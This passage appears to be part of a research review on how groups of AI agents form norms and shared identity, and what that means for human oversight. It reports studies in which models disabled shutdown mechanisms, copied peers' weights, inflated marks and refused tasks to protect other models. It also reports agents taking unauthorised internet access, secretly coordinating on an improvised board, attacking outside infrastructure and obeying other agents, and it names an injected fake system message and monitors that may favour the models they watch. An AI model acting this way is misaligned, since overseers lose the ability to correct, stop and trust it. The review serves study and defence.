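One planted idea concerned the treatment of AI. Early in the chain, a message asked its reader to write down a stance on AI rights and to ensure that no mind went "to erasure without being witnessed". Later in the chain, the stance on rights had disappeared, but a "Chain of Minds" remained, in which each mind wakes without memory of the earlier ones and chooses to treat the next as real. The surviving part is close to a collective self-narrative because it describes what agents are and how they are connected.

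Other ideas changed in similar ways. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into advice about dependence on ordinary computer infrastructure. These weaker versions spread about as well as the originals. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the changes to repeated retelling and to OpenClaw's persona file, whose emphasis on helpfulness mixed with the message. Messages that included an instruction to copy them word for word kept their content better.

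The chain shows that a story can survive many memory resets, but it does not show that agents would start such a story or choose to spread it. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the messages and kept the versions that spread best. The messages also told their readers to pass them on. Nothing comparable shaped the notes about overwork or the grievance posts on Moltbook. Newer, more capable models tended to resist the messages, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them.

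The successful messages often turned to consciousness, persistence and "resonance", largely regardless of their subject. One about whales described insights "still trembling from the deep". These themes probably come partly from a shared prior, since they also dominate many models' conversations with themselves. So an observer who found similar language in many agents' notes could not infer that it had spread from one agent to another.

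### What models do for one another

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studies how models treat other models. It defines welfare regard as a tendency to weigh how an action may help or harm a possible subject of welfare, for that subject's own sake. Regard may concern the subject's experiences or its preferences. The two are hard to separate in practice, because giving a struggling agent more resources might spare it a bad experience or help it get what it wants.

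Cassel and colleagues tested five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) in seven settings. In each setting, the researchers measured the conduct of a responder, which could help or harm a recipient.

| Setting | Situation | What counts as apparent regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | a reviewer insults the responder's subagent | comforting the subagent or reporting the reviewer |
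| Coworker, computing queue | the responder's jobs leave no room for the recipient's | giving up places in the queue |
| Coworker, software testing | both agents need testing capacity | giving up capacity |
| Coworker, procurement | both agents need resources | giving resources to the recipient |
| Peer | the recipient is struggling with a proof | offering comfort or help |
| Monitor | one agent is harsh to another | intervening |
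| Researcher | a user requests an experiment that could harm a model | objecting, refusing or adding protections |

Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard in 38% of cases on average, and the other four models in 27 to 32%. Results differed widely between settings. Grok had the second-lowest average but gave up places in the queue most often and intervened most often as a monitor. Claude came first in three of the seven settings. A different selection of settings could easily change the ranking.

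Models that offered kind words did not reliably offer practical help. Claude comforted others more readily than it shared resources with them, while GPT did the reverse. Grok never comforted a struggling peer, yet it gave up the most places in the queue. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subagent they managed in 43% of sessions, compared with 14% for a struggling peer. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managers may take more responsibility for others. However, the situations also differed, since the subagent had been insulted and the peer only had a difficult proof.

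The researcher setting gave models the most freedom. The user might request an experiment that gave a model an impossible task, trained it in a way that compromised its reports about itself, or made it a false promise. The user did not describe welfare as a problem. In experiments with impossible tasks, Claude added a way for the subject to leave 29% of the time, GPT 18% and Gemini 2%. Claude also wrote a message explaining the experiment afterwards in 15% of cases. When asked to train a model in a way that would compromise its reports about its own welfare, Claude refused 98% of the time and Kimi 28%.

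Protections were much more common for some stated purposes than others. Across the models, among experiments with impossible tasks, protections appeared in 3% of those that measured cheating, 33% of those that measured emotional instability and 43% of those where the user was merely curious. Protections and expressions of concern were also more common when the user described the work as AI welfare research rather than safety research. As in the overwork experiment, the model may have inferred from the framing which role to play.

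### Behaviour that looks like concern

Cassel and colleagues repeatedly caution that behavior consistent with regard for another's welfare doesn't prove such regard. A model that comforts another may simply dislike text that resembles distress, follow human manners, or apply its training in helpfulness to a new recipient. It may also assume that they share a goal, or see them both as part of one group. The last possibility also applies to the sacrifices on OpenAI's board, since agents that saw the swarm as a larger self would have been helping themselves.

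Whether the recipient has any welfare is a further question. A child can comfort a doll out of real concern, although the doll feels nothing. Similarly, a model could care about another model that has no welfare, or ignore one that does. Cassel and colleagues also had to assume that what is good for people, such as kindness or a way out of a distressing situation, would be good for a model.

Two further tests varied Claude's situation to examine its possible motive. In one, Claude could continue its own task or abandon it to help a peer, whose message came in five scripted versions. Claude kept working when the peer expressed no distress or a moderate amount, but almost always helped when the distress was high. In the other, intervening in a hostile conversation meant leaving other conversations unreviewed. Claude always intervened when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less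 often as that number rose towards 200. This result comes from three of the six conversations in which Claude could intervene. In the other three, the number left unreviewed made no difference.

Either concern for others or good manners would produce both patterns. A person who follows a rule about when to console a colleague also responds to how upset the colleague seems and how busy they themselves are. Expressed distress also isn't a reliable sign of need. In the queue experiment, for example, one Gemini recipient sent a fake system message telling the other agent to cancel its jobs, though the responders generally recognised such tricks.

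Claude also voiced more concern about larger models. Cassel and colleagues asked it to design experiments on 66 different open models. They gave no information about a model's size beyond its name, which might include "32B" for 32 billion parameters, for example. The rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. Once size was accounted for, a model's capability did not help predict Claude's concern. Claude once justified a deceptive experiment on a very small model by writing that lying to it "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

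A belief that larger models are more likely to have experiences would explain this pattern, and Claude sometimes gave similar reasons. The result is evidence about what Claude says and does when it reads a model's name, not about whether larger models have more welfare.

Changing Claude's own role had some of the strongest effects. In the software-testing setting, Claude gave up capacity about as often as the test allowed when its instructions made it responsible for all the agents, but gave up almost none when they made it responsible only for its own service. Cassel and colleagues take such sensitivity as a sign that the regard may not be deeply internalised. However, people also share more readily when sharing is part of their job, so this sensitivity alone doesn't show that the regard is shallow.

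### Favouring a model's own family

Claude showed apparent regard in 48% of cases when the recipient was another Claude model and in 36% when the recipient was another company's model. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated Grok models worse than other models. Claude's preference appeared in five of the seven settings, though the gap in the monitor setting disappeared when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test. Gemini's preference came mainly from the manager and peer settings.

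Models from one family might cooperate more easily because they write alike. To rule this out, Cassel and colleagues swapped the models' labels in the procurement setting. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. The label had a statistically significant effect, and the actual model did not.

This is more direct evidence of a shared identity than anything on Moltbook or OpenAI's board, because Claude treated agents differently only because of the model family it believed they belonged to. In some sessions, Claude's words also suggest a shared identity. When a user asked it to build a tool for distressing Claude Sonnet 4.6, it described that model as "roughly me". But in 71% of the sessions with a Claude recipient, neither Claude's output nor the summary of its reasoning mentioned the recipient's identity. Claude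 usually said that it shared with a supposed Claude model because this was efficient, and that it refused a supposed outsider because it needed to focus on its own task.

Trust could produce the same behaviour without any sense of belonging, since Claude might expect a Claude model to use the resources well. In the procurement setting, however, Claude rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as about equally capable. Models in general also don't seem to place similar trust in the Claude label, since the five models treated Gemini best on average. Trust in another agent's honesty or values remains a possible explanation, because a capability rating doesn't measure either.

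Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, examined a further reason to cooperate with similar models, using problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, defecting pays more. But an agent that expects a copy of itself to make the same choice may reason differently. Let s be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice:

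- cooperating gives 3s points on average;
- defecting gives s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s.

Cooperating then looks better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. An agent that accepts the reasoning can cooperate with its own kind purely for its own benefit.

Kundu and colleagues told models how similar they were to the other player and found that this could induce cooperation, but models differed drastically in how they responded. The data behind the similarity score made little or no difference. When models instead judged another model's reasoning themselves, they consistently rated it very similar to their own. An agent that judges similarity this way might count many outsiders as its own kind.

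### Learning favouritism by watching others

A model's name carries associations from training. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) instead used arbitrary group labels, as in the original experiments with people that Tajfel and Turner describe. Agents played ten rounds of a game about sharing points and then made single decisions that differed in only one respect. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

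A group label alone produced strong favouritism only when agents gave up nothing by giving points to others. Once agents could keep the points for themselves, the effect fell sharply in every model that had shown it. Favouritism depended instead on how the agents had seen groups behave. When Chen wrote the history so that everyone treated both groups equally, favouritism fell almost to zero. When agents saw their own group favour the other side, they did the same. Stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's own record when it conflicted with the behaviour of its group.

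This is closer to an emergent norm than a built-in preference for insiders, because changing the precedents changed how the agents behaved. But the experiment doesn't show that agents expected disapproval for sharing equally, so in Bicchieri's terms it is evidence of a descriptive norm, not a social one.

Cassel and colleagues' result need not conflict with Chen's, even though Claude responded to a label when it had its own task to finish. "Opus 4.8" names a model that Claude may regard as itself, whereas an arbitrary group has no meaning until its members act. Chen's result suggests that agents on a forum could learn to favour one another even if they began without any such preference, or learn the opposite from different examples.

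### Protecting other models from shutdown

Shutdown has far more serious consequences for the recipient than an insult or a delayed job. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models in scenarios about a fictional company called OpenBrain. A model had to grade another model's work or manage a server that held the other model's weights. It could learn from documents in the scenario about its past dealings with the other model, and that doing the job faithfully would lead to that model's shutdown. Nobody told it to prevent the shutdown.

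All seven models sometimes protected another model from shutdown by raising its marks when it performed poorly, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials if it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials and once changed a file's date so that the file would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead. It refused tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

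The models protected trusted partners most, but all of them also protected uncooperative ones to some extent. Most resisted their own shutdown more when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with a peer present and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". A model's stated reasons for resisting its own shutdown can therefore be partly about another model.

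Critics of earlier shutdown experiments argued that the prompts produced the behaviour. Kahn cites a Google DeepMind team which found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language and did not mention protecting the other model. This answers the objection about goals, but the scenarios contained other cues. They described a close partnership and then a threat to one partner, which is a familiar plot that a model may continue. The researchers also told models that nobody would monitor their written reasoning, which may have suggested a story about secrecy.

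The researchers list role-playing, imitation of training text and an overgeneralised aversion to harm among the possible causes. Fortune (2026) also quotes them raising the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity". Song told Kahn that they didn't know the mechanism, but argued that the practical need for monitoring is the same whatever the cause.

If models protect one another out of solidarity among AIs, they should protect other AIs more than they protect people. At the time of Kahn's report, the team had not tested whether models would also protect a human employee facing dismissal. A later replication compared the two cases in four models, with the same relationship history, and found no significant difference between an AI and a human colleague. It also confirmed that good relationships increased protection, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original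 rates by more than 20 percentage points.

A general reluctance to harm a colleague explains these results better than loyalty to AIs as a group. Other experiments also count against such loyalty. Cassel and colleagues cite research in which most models sent less money to AI partners than to humans in trust games, and a simulation of scarcity in which GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials. Claude's preference for the Claude label is therefore better evidence of attachment to one family of models than of loyalty to AIs in general.

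## What group behaviour among agents means for human oversight

Oversight is how people see, judge, correct and stop what AI systems do. Much of it deals with one model or one run at a time, as when a developer tests a model before release, a second model reviews an agent's commands, or an engineer reads a log. Shared norms or a shared identity among agents could weaken this kind of oversight in several ways. For most of these, the evidence that a group changed what agents did is stronger than the evidence that they acted out of loyalty to the group.

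### What tests of single agents miss

A developer can test a model thoroughly on its own and still be surprised by what many copies of it do together. One reason is collective bias. Populations in the naming game favoured letters that their members didn't favour at the start. Another reason is that behaviour too rare to show up in tests can appear when many more agents are running. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave a message for other agents without any prompting, and half would join in once they found it. A developer that runs 1,000 single-agent tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no such message. If it then launches 30,000 agents that share a server, the chance that at least one leaves a message is about 95%, and thousands might join in.

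Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when one agent's request for help drew in about 1,200 agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, but they ran no experiments to check this.

Tests of single agents can still reveal a lot if they include the right text. Researchers predicted naming-game results by giving one model made-up histories. A developer could similarly show one agent a scripted message board and see whether it joins. Individual agents' reasoning also contained many warning signs in July, when many wrote that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, but this doesn't establish whether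 the same would be true of agents reading a busy message board.

### Following a majority or a superior

The majority-following experiments didn't test conduct that developers train models to refuse. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) came closer. The researchers had six models play 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest. One agent made a request from a public collection of prompts that models should refuse, and GPT-5 judged whether the other agent complied. The requester had the higher rank in one version and the lower rank in another.

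| Model | Complied with a lower-ranking agent | Complied with a higher-ranking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Every model complied more often with a superior, and superiors were also better at persuading the other agent in a separate test. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says the models are "simply copying" the dynamics of human conversation.

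The effect is small, though. Agents refused a superior about nine times in ten, and some requests were as mild as telling a dirty joke. People who checked GPT-5's verdicts agreed with them only about four times in five, which is a lot of error when the gaps are two to four percentage points. If the errors were equally common in both versions, however, they would have made the gaps look smaller. The experiment also had no version in which the requester had equal rank or none, so it can't show whether a superior gets agents to do things they would otherwise refuse or whether agents are just more willing to refuse a subordinate.

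Vijjini and colleagues conclude that rank matters less to larger models, but their figures conflict. Their comparison of model sizes puts the gap between compliance with superiors and with subordinates at 2.0 points for the small Llama model and 1.1 for the large one. Their main results put the large model's gap at 2.1 points, which would mean that size made no difference. Instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers told GPT-5 not to comply with harmful requests, it complied with 0.2% of those from subordinates and 0.3% of those from superiors. Smaller models improved much less.

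*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may not defer to another just because the other has higher status. When the more capable of two models also had the higher status, it deferred to its partner 37% of the time, 41 percentage points less often than its partner deferred to it. When the weaker model had the higher status, both deferred about 75% of the time and status had no effect. This is a concern for any developer that puts a small, cheap model in charge of stronger ones.

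On OpenAI's board, the agent resumed its attack after another agent posted GO, although nobody with official authority had ordered it to. OpenAI concluded that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". The agent may have been deferring to a coordinator, but it could equally have been following instructions as it ordinarily does, in this case from the wrong source.

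### Treating the group as the authority

An agent that is unsure whether it may do something can ask a person, stop, or ask other agents. Agents on the board asked one another for consent and told the group about a leaked key. The investigators found none that tried to tell a person about the attack, so an overseer who relied on agents to report it would not have learned of it.

It is less clear that the group caused this silence. On 8 May, before there was any message board, an agent in training could not open the online files its spreadsheet task required. OpenAI reports that it spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to get internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The July test also gave agents no person to talk to. A fairer experiment would give every agent a working way to reach a person, then compare agents that can read a message board with agents that can't.

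### Messages that people struggle to read

The agents on the board often understood one another's messages better than the investigators did. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They never found out what "binding the forge" meant in another message. The agents also shared at least 5,855 files, split into about a million pieces. The investigators decoded 77% of these files but ran or inspected far fewer.

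The agents did all of this in clipped English and standard file formats, without needing a secret language. Their conventions also helped the investigators, who could use the tags to sort messages by purpose. The board would have been harder for both agents and people to search if each agent had used its own labels. A group that worked together for months might develop much more obscure shorthand, but the board lasted only days, so it offers little evidence about that.

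### Monitors that side with the models they watch

Developers use models to monitor other models because agents produce far more text than people can read. A monitor that favoured the models it watched could overlook misconduct or raise their marks. In the experiments on protecting other models from shutdown, models sometimes inflated a peer's marks. Fortune reports that the researchers warned this could undermine oversight of agents.

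Wijk and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they investigated the July incident. They had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, although some of the agents under investigation were running on the same model. They acknowledge that they would have struggled to notice if it had misled them. It did report a great deal of incriminating behaviour, which a monitor loyal to those agents would have had reason to leave out.

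OpenAI also found that its monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, were very effective at flagging the July activity afterwards. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of what happened, so this doesn't show how well the monitors would have done in July. They weren't running on the test then, which explains the failure more simply than any sympathy between models.

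Using a monitor from another company might help if models favour their own family, as Claude did in some experiments. It would help less if models are generally reluctant to harm a colleague. The replication that found similar protection for human and AI colleagues is some evidence for this second explanation.

### Practices that outlast their agents

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has written. Agents that found OpenAI's board after 13 July began signing messages the way earlier agents had, and a HOLD could stay in force long after the agent that posted it had stopped. Notes can pass on attitudes too, as they did in the overwork study.

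Practices that persist only as text are fairly easy to end, because people can delete the text. They can do this without destroying the evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised software store offline on 5 July, it kept the old storage and later brought a new instance online. But deleting text doesn't remove a habit that has become part of the model, and OpenAI's agents were soon communicating again.

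### How group habits could reach later models

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that whatever the model did in successful attempts becomes more likely. Suppose one agent leaves an answer where others can find it, and a second agent looks around, finds the answer and passes its task. Training then makes that whole sequence of actions more likely, including the search for messages, even though nobody intended to reward communication.

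A small advantage can compound quickly over rounds of training. Suppose 1% of agents look for messages, and these agents succeed twice as often as the rest. If each round makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its success rate, the odds that an agent looks for messages double every round. The share rises to 2%, 4% and then 7.5%, and passes half after seven rounds. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a habit can spread through a model's later copies without any of them reading the original messages.

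OpenAI's review of past training supports part of this account. OpenAI says that training reinforced the improvised communication it found. However, only the more serious exchanges became more common in the run it examined, while the overall rate of exchanges stayed roughly constant. Training may have favoured the exchanges that helped agents pass. But attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more common in that run, so the increase could reflect a broader habit of looking for shortcuts. Training one copy with the channel open and another with it closed would help distinguish between these explanations.

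Agents' posts could also end up in the training data for new models. Anyone can read Moltbook, and news articles quote messages from OpenAI's board. If models learn their characters from training text, as Marks and colleagues argue, many posts in which agents call themselves a collective might make a later model more likely to write that way, even in its first conversation with another agent. Researchers could then mistake a tendency the agents share from training for something they had worked out together.

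This second route is more speculative. At an average of 100 words each, Moltbook's 4 million posts would total about 400 million words, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a large model's training text. They could still matter for subjects with little other writing, such as how agents address one another. OpenAI plans to filter more strictly for synthetic data (text generated by models) that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. Comparing models trained with and without agents' posts would test this route directly.

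### The warnings before July

OpenAI staff publicly described the earlier message boards at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks later, gives a less reassuring account.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test and found that they were using the software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The test continued until the store crashed a week later.

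OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it wrote "could have". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that companies could simply read their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring".

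Reading the logs would have helped in July, but in May and June staff had already seen the board and didn't treat it as an emergency, so the agents didn't need to hide it. Their judgement is easier to understand given that OpenAI trains agents to communicate and that a test of hacking skills is bound to set off some security alarms. Staff apparently missed that agents on separate tasks had found one another, which OpenAI had tried to prevent.

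### When group behaviour helps, or explains little

Norms can also restrain agents. One agent's veto stopped another from emailing a dataset's owner, and some agents on Moltbook objected to spam and risky instructions. OpenAI reports that a few agents on its board took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. An overseer would want more agents to object in such cases, preferably to a person and without destroying anything.

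Systems are also often designed for agents to cooperate. Delangue told Forlini that he was "not so surprised" by the agents' collaboration, because it is a trend in the industry. Hugging Face itself hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board. A ban on all communication between agents would prevent these uses along with the harmful ones.

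Much of what happened in July may have had little to do with group identity. *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before OpenAI had released the agents' reasoning, describes the events as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Later evidence about the agents' motives largely fits this account, but it explains less well why some agents helped others to their own disadvantage.

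The remedy depends on why the agents helped one another. If they did so because their tasks were impossible, developers should fix the tasks and reward agents for saying that they can't finish. If the agents were loyal to the group, they would keep helping one another even when every task was possible.

### Proposed safeguards

OpenAI's first response is to control which agents can communicate. It is moving risky work into more isolated virtual machines, restricting their network access in several independent layers, and removing or hardening the services they share. Using several layers makes sense because OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents in July, and that isolation failed. Agents could exchange messages through any service that many of them can write to, so a developer has to look for such services before agents find them.

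Where agents need to cooperate, a developer can give them a shared channel, like OpenAI's official collaboration tool, and keep a complete log of it. The developer could also record which agent wrote each message, whereas agents on the improvised board could post under any name. The log helps only if somebody or a reliable monitor reads it, and agents may still use another channel if the official one doesn't meet their needs. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but the models must still accept instructions from legitimate coordinators, or useful teams will work less well.

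Agents also need a clear way to stop and report a problem to people. OpenAI says it now rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This removes some of the pressure to cheat, but someone still has to act on the reports. OpenAI is therefore setting rules for who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, the first 53 agents took three hours to gather on the main board, so a response within an hour could have stopped the board while it was small.

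Another option is to use different models for the agents in a group, or at least for an agent and its monitor, so that they don't share the same habits and blind spots. The evidence for this is mixed. Copies of one model agree easily, but agents running two different models also cooperated on OpenAI's board, and a simulated community of two models was about as predictable as communities of one model. Varying the models may help more with monitoring than with preventing cooperation.

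Developers can also test whole groups before deployment. OpenAI plans to expand its evaluations of interactions between agents. Such tests should include many agents, long runs and some tasks that can't be completed, since those conditions came together in July. Developers should also repeat the tests, because identical groups can end up behaving differently. These tests are expensive, and one with a few dozen agents could miss a behaviour that only one agent in 10,000 would start. Scripted messages would make smaller tests more useful, because developers wouldn't have to wait for an agent to write the message that starts the behaviour.

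Finally, other developers can learn from an incident only if the company involved discloses it. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems. Voluntary disclosure leaves the company in control of what outsiders can examine. OpenAI limited the independent investigation to certain dates and questions, excluding its own handling of the warnings, and could remove non-public information from the final text. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents.

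Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to disclose serious incidents would reduce that pressure, because investigators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access to the next incident. To cover cases like this one, the duty would have to apply to internal tests as well as released products, and to unauthorised communication between agents before it leads to an attack.

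## How to measure norms and shared identity

Researchers can turn the definitions of convention, norm and shared identity into tests. Each test changes one thing, such as what an agent has read or whose name is on a message, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Without such a comparison, it is hard to distinguish influence between agents from other causes of their behaviour, such as shared instructions or imitation of training text.

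### Conventions: a worked example

Take the two labels for finished tasks, DONE and CLOSED. A researcher sets up 20 separate populations, each with 24 copies of one model, lets each work on its own task list for a week, and counts the labels. Beforehand, the researcher asks 1,000 fresh copies to choose a label alone. This solo baseline has to use the same prompt and files as the populations, with the labels in random order. These are four possible results:

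| Choose DONE when alone | After a week | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | all 20 populations use DONE | shared prior |
| 50% | 11 use DONE and 9 use CLOSED, each almost unanimously | convention |
| 50% | all 20 populations use DONE | collective bias |
| 50% | both labels are about equally common in every population | no common practice |

Chance is a poor explanation for the second and third rows. In the second row, if 24 agents each chose one of the two labels at random, at least 23 would agree only about once in 336,000 tries. In the third, if each population were equally likely to settle on either label, all 20 would match about once in 524,000 tries.

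Real results will be less tidy, so it helps to have a single number for how much the populations differ:

F = variance of the populations' shares ÷ p(1 − p)

Each population's share is the proportion of its agents that use DONE, and p is the proportion across all populations. If agents choose independently, F is about 1/24, or 0.04, whatever their preference. If 11 populations have 23 agents using DONE and the other nine have one each, F is 0.84. The populations hardly differ in either the first row or the third, so F is low in both, and only the solo baseline can distinguish the two rows.

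Even a strong shared prior doesn't rule out a convention. Agents that prefer DONE may also follow precedent, but nobody would notice while both lead them to use DONE. The researcher can check by filling some populations' histories with CLOSED. If those populations keep using CLOSED, they are following precedent. If they drift back to DONE, the prior is stronger than precedent.

Twenty populations are enough to detect a convention but not a modest collective bias. If both labels were equally likely to win, DONE would win in 6 to 14 of the 20 populations about 96% of the time. If DONE had a 65% chance of winning in each population, the result would still fall in that range three times out of four. A bias is even harder to detect when there are more options. In the ten-letter naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues ran 40 populations for each of two models, 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for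 Llama 2. With 20 runs and ten equally likely letters, the chance that some letter wins at least five times by luck is more than one in three.

If nobody took a solo baseline, a researcher can compare a statistical model that includes the agents' contacts with one that leaves them out. El and colleagues did this for simulated communities. Their rule, which used the actual network, scored 75 to 86 when predicting the next round. A version that used only each agent's persona and the question scored 45 to 61, and one in which every agent followed the community's average opinion scored 54 to 74. So it mattered which other agents each agent heard from. The same comparison would be weaker evidence on a public forum, because agents that follow one another may have been alike to begin with.

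### Norms

To study a norm, a researcher first has to list the occasions when an agent could have broken it, then record whether the agent did, who responded and what the agent did on the next occasion. Comparing an agent's behavior before and after a rebuke isn't enough to show that the rebuke changed it, because agents tend to get rebuked when they behave unusually badly, and many would behave better next time anyway.

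A platform could avoid this problem by delaying a random half of the rebukes. Suppose it does this for 400 rebukes about a harmless formatting rule. Of the 200 agents rebuked at once, 90 break the rule at the next opportunity, compared with 120 of the 200 whose rebukes are delayed. The rebukes would have cut repeat violations by 15 percentage points, from 60% to 45%, with a margin of error of about ten points. The platform should not delay rebukes about leaked addresses, because that could hurt someone.

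A drop in violations shows that the rebuke worked, but an agent may simply obey any instruction it reads. To test for the expectations in Bicchieri's definition, the researcher can vary two statements in the agent's context: whether most other agents follow the rule, and whether most think that everyone should. If only the first statement matters, the rule is a descriptive norm. If the agent follows the rule only when told that both are true, it is a social norm. If neither matters, the rule probably comes from the agent's training or instructions.

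Agents on OpenAI's message board often told one another to HOLD, which gives researchers many possible violations to count. Counting them would require a list of every agent that read a HOLD and could have broken it. Wijk and colleagues had a model pick out up to ten important messages that an agent read in each stretch of its transcript, but only messages that the agent reacted to in some way. The data could therefore leave out agents that read a HOLD and ignored it, which would make agents look more obedient than they were.

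### Shared identity

The basic test is to send an agent the same request for help, labelled as coming from a member of its group, an outsider or a person. In each case, the agent should have to give up the same amount to help and have the same chance of getting something back. Otherwise it may favour members only because it expects to meet them again. The researcher should also swap the labels between the actual senders, as Cassel and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the label from that of the sender's writing.

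A test of favouritism needs to vary how much the agent gives up to help. Chen's agents strongly favoured an arbitrary group only when giving required no sacrifice, so testing only that case would exaggerate favouritism. The same test could understate favouritism when a label means more to the agent. The agent might help everyone when it gives up little, but only its own group when it gives up a lot. A useful summary is the largest sacrifice at which the agent still helps half the time, measured separately for members and outsiders.

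The same method could show whom the agents on OpenAI's board counted as "peers". A researcher would restore an agent's context to the moment it read a request, change the sender to another company's agent, and rerun the model many times.

### Collective self-narratives

Agents with a shared prior can produce similar stories without copying, so a repeated arbitrary detail is better evidence of copying, and a repeated mistake is even better. For example, PHASEONE10841 had a mistaken belief about how the board began. The board's records contradict that belief, so if later agents had repeated it in their own accounts of the group, they would almost certainly have got it from one another.

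A researcher could plant such a detail in one agent's account and compare agents that read it with similar agents that didn't, much as Li and colleagues used random posts for comparison on Moltbook. The researcher would then clear the agents' contexts but keep their notes, and later clear some agents' notes too. Finally, the researcher would add new agents that can read only other agents' retellings. If these newcomers repeat the detail and use "we" to apply it to themselves, the story has become collective.

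Something close to a cleared context happened by accident in July, when the agents' machines crashed and restarted. The agents' memory went back to an earlier state, but their messages stayed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that reasoned about seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. Comparing such agents before and after a restart would show how much of their view of the group they recovered from the board.

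### Is the group more than the sum of its parts?

Some researchers want a general measure of group behaviour that doesn't depend on finding a particular norm or story. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposed one based on mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. Riedl's score for a group of n agents is

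S = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t ; V_t+1)

V_t is some feature of the whole group at time t, and X_k,t is what agent k does at that time. To calculate the score, we first measure how well each agent's X_k,t predicts the group feature at the next time step, and add up the results for all n agents. We then subtract that total from how well V_t predicts the same feature.

For example, two agents that each choose an early or a late shift every day can have a positive score. Each agent's choice looks random, with equal odds for either shift, but the two always choose the same shift on odd days and different shifts on even days. An observer who sees whether they match today can predict with certainty whether they will match tomorrow, which amounts to one bit of information. Seeing only one agent's choice gives no information about tomorrow's match, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

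Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out the theory behind the score. For two agents X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, they split the information as follows:

I(X₁, X₂ ; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. One proposal counts a group's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

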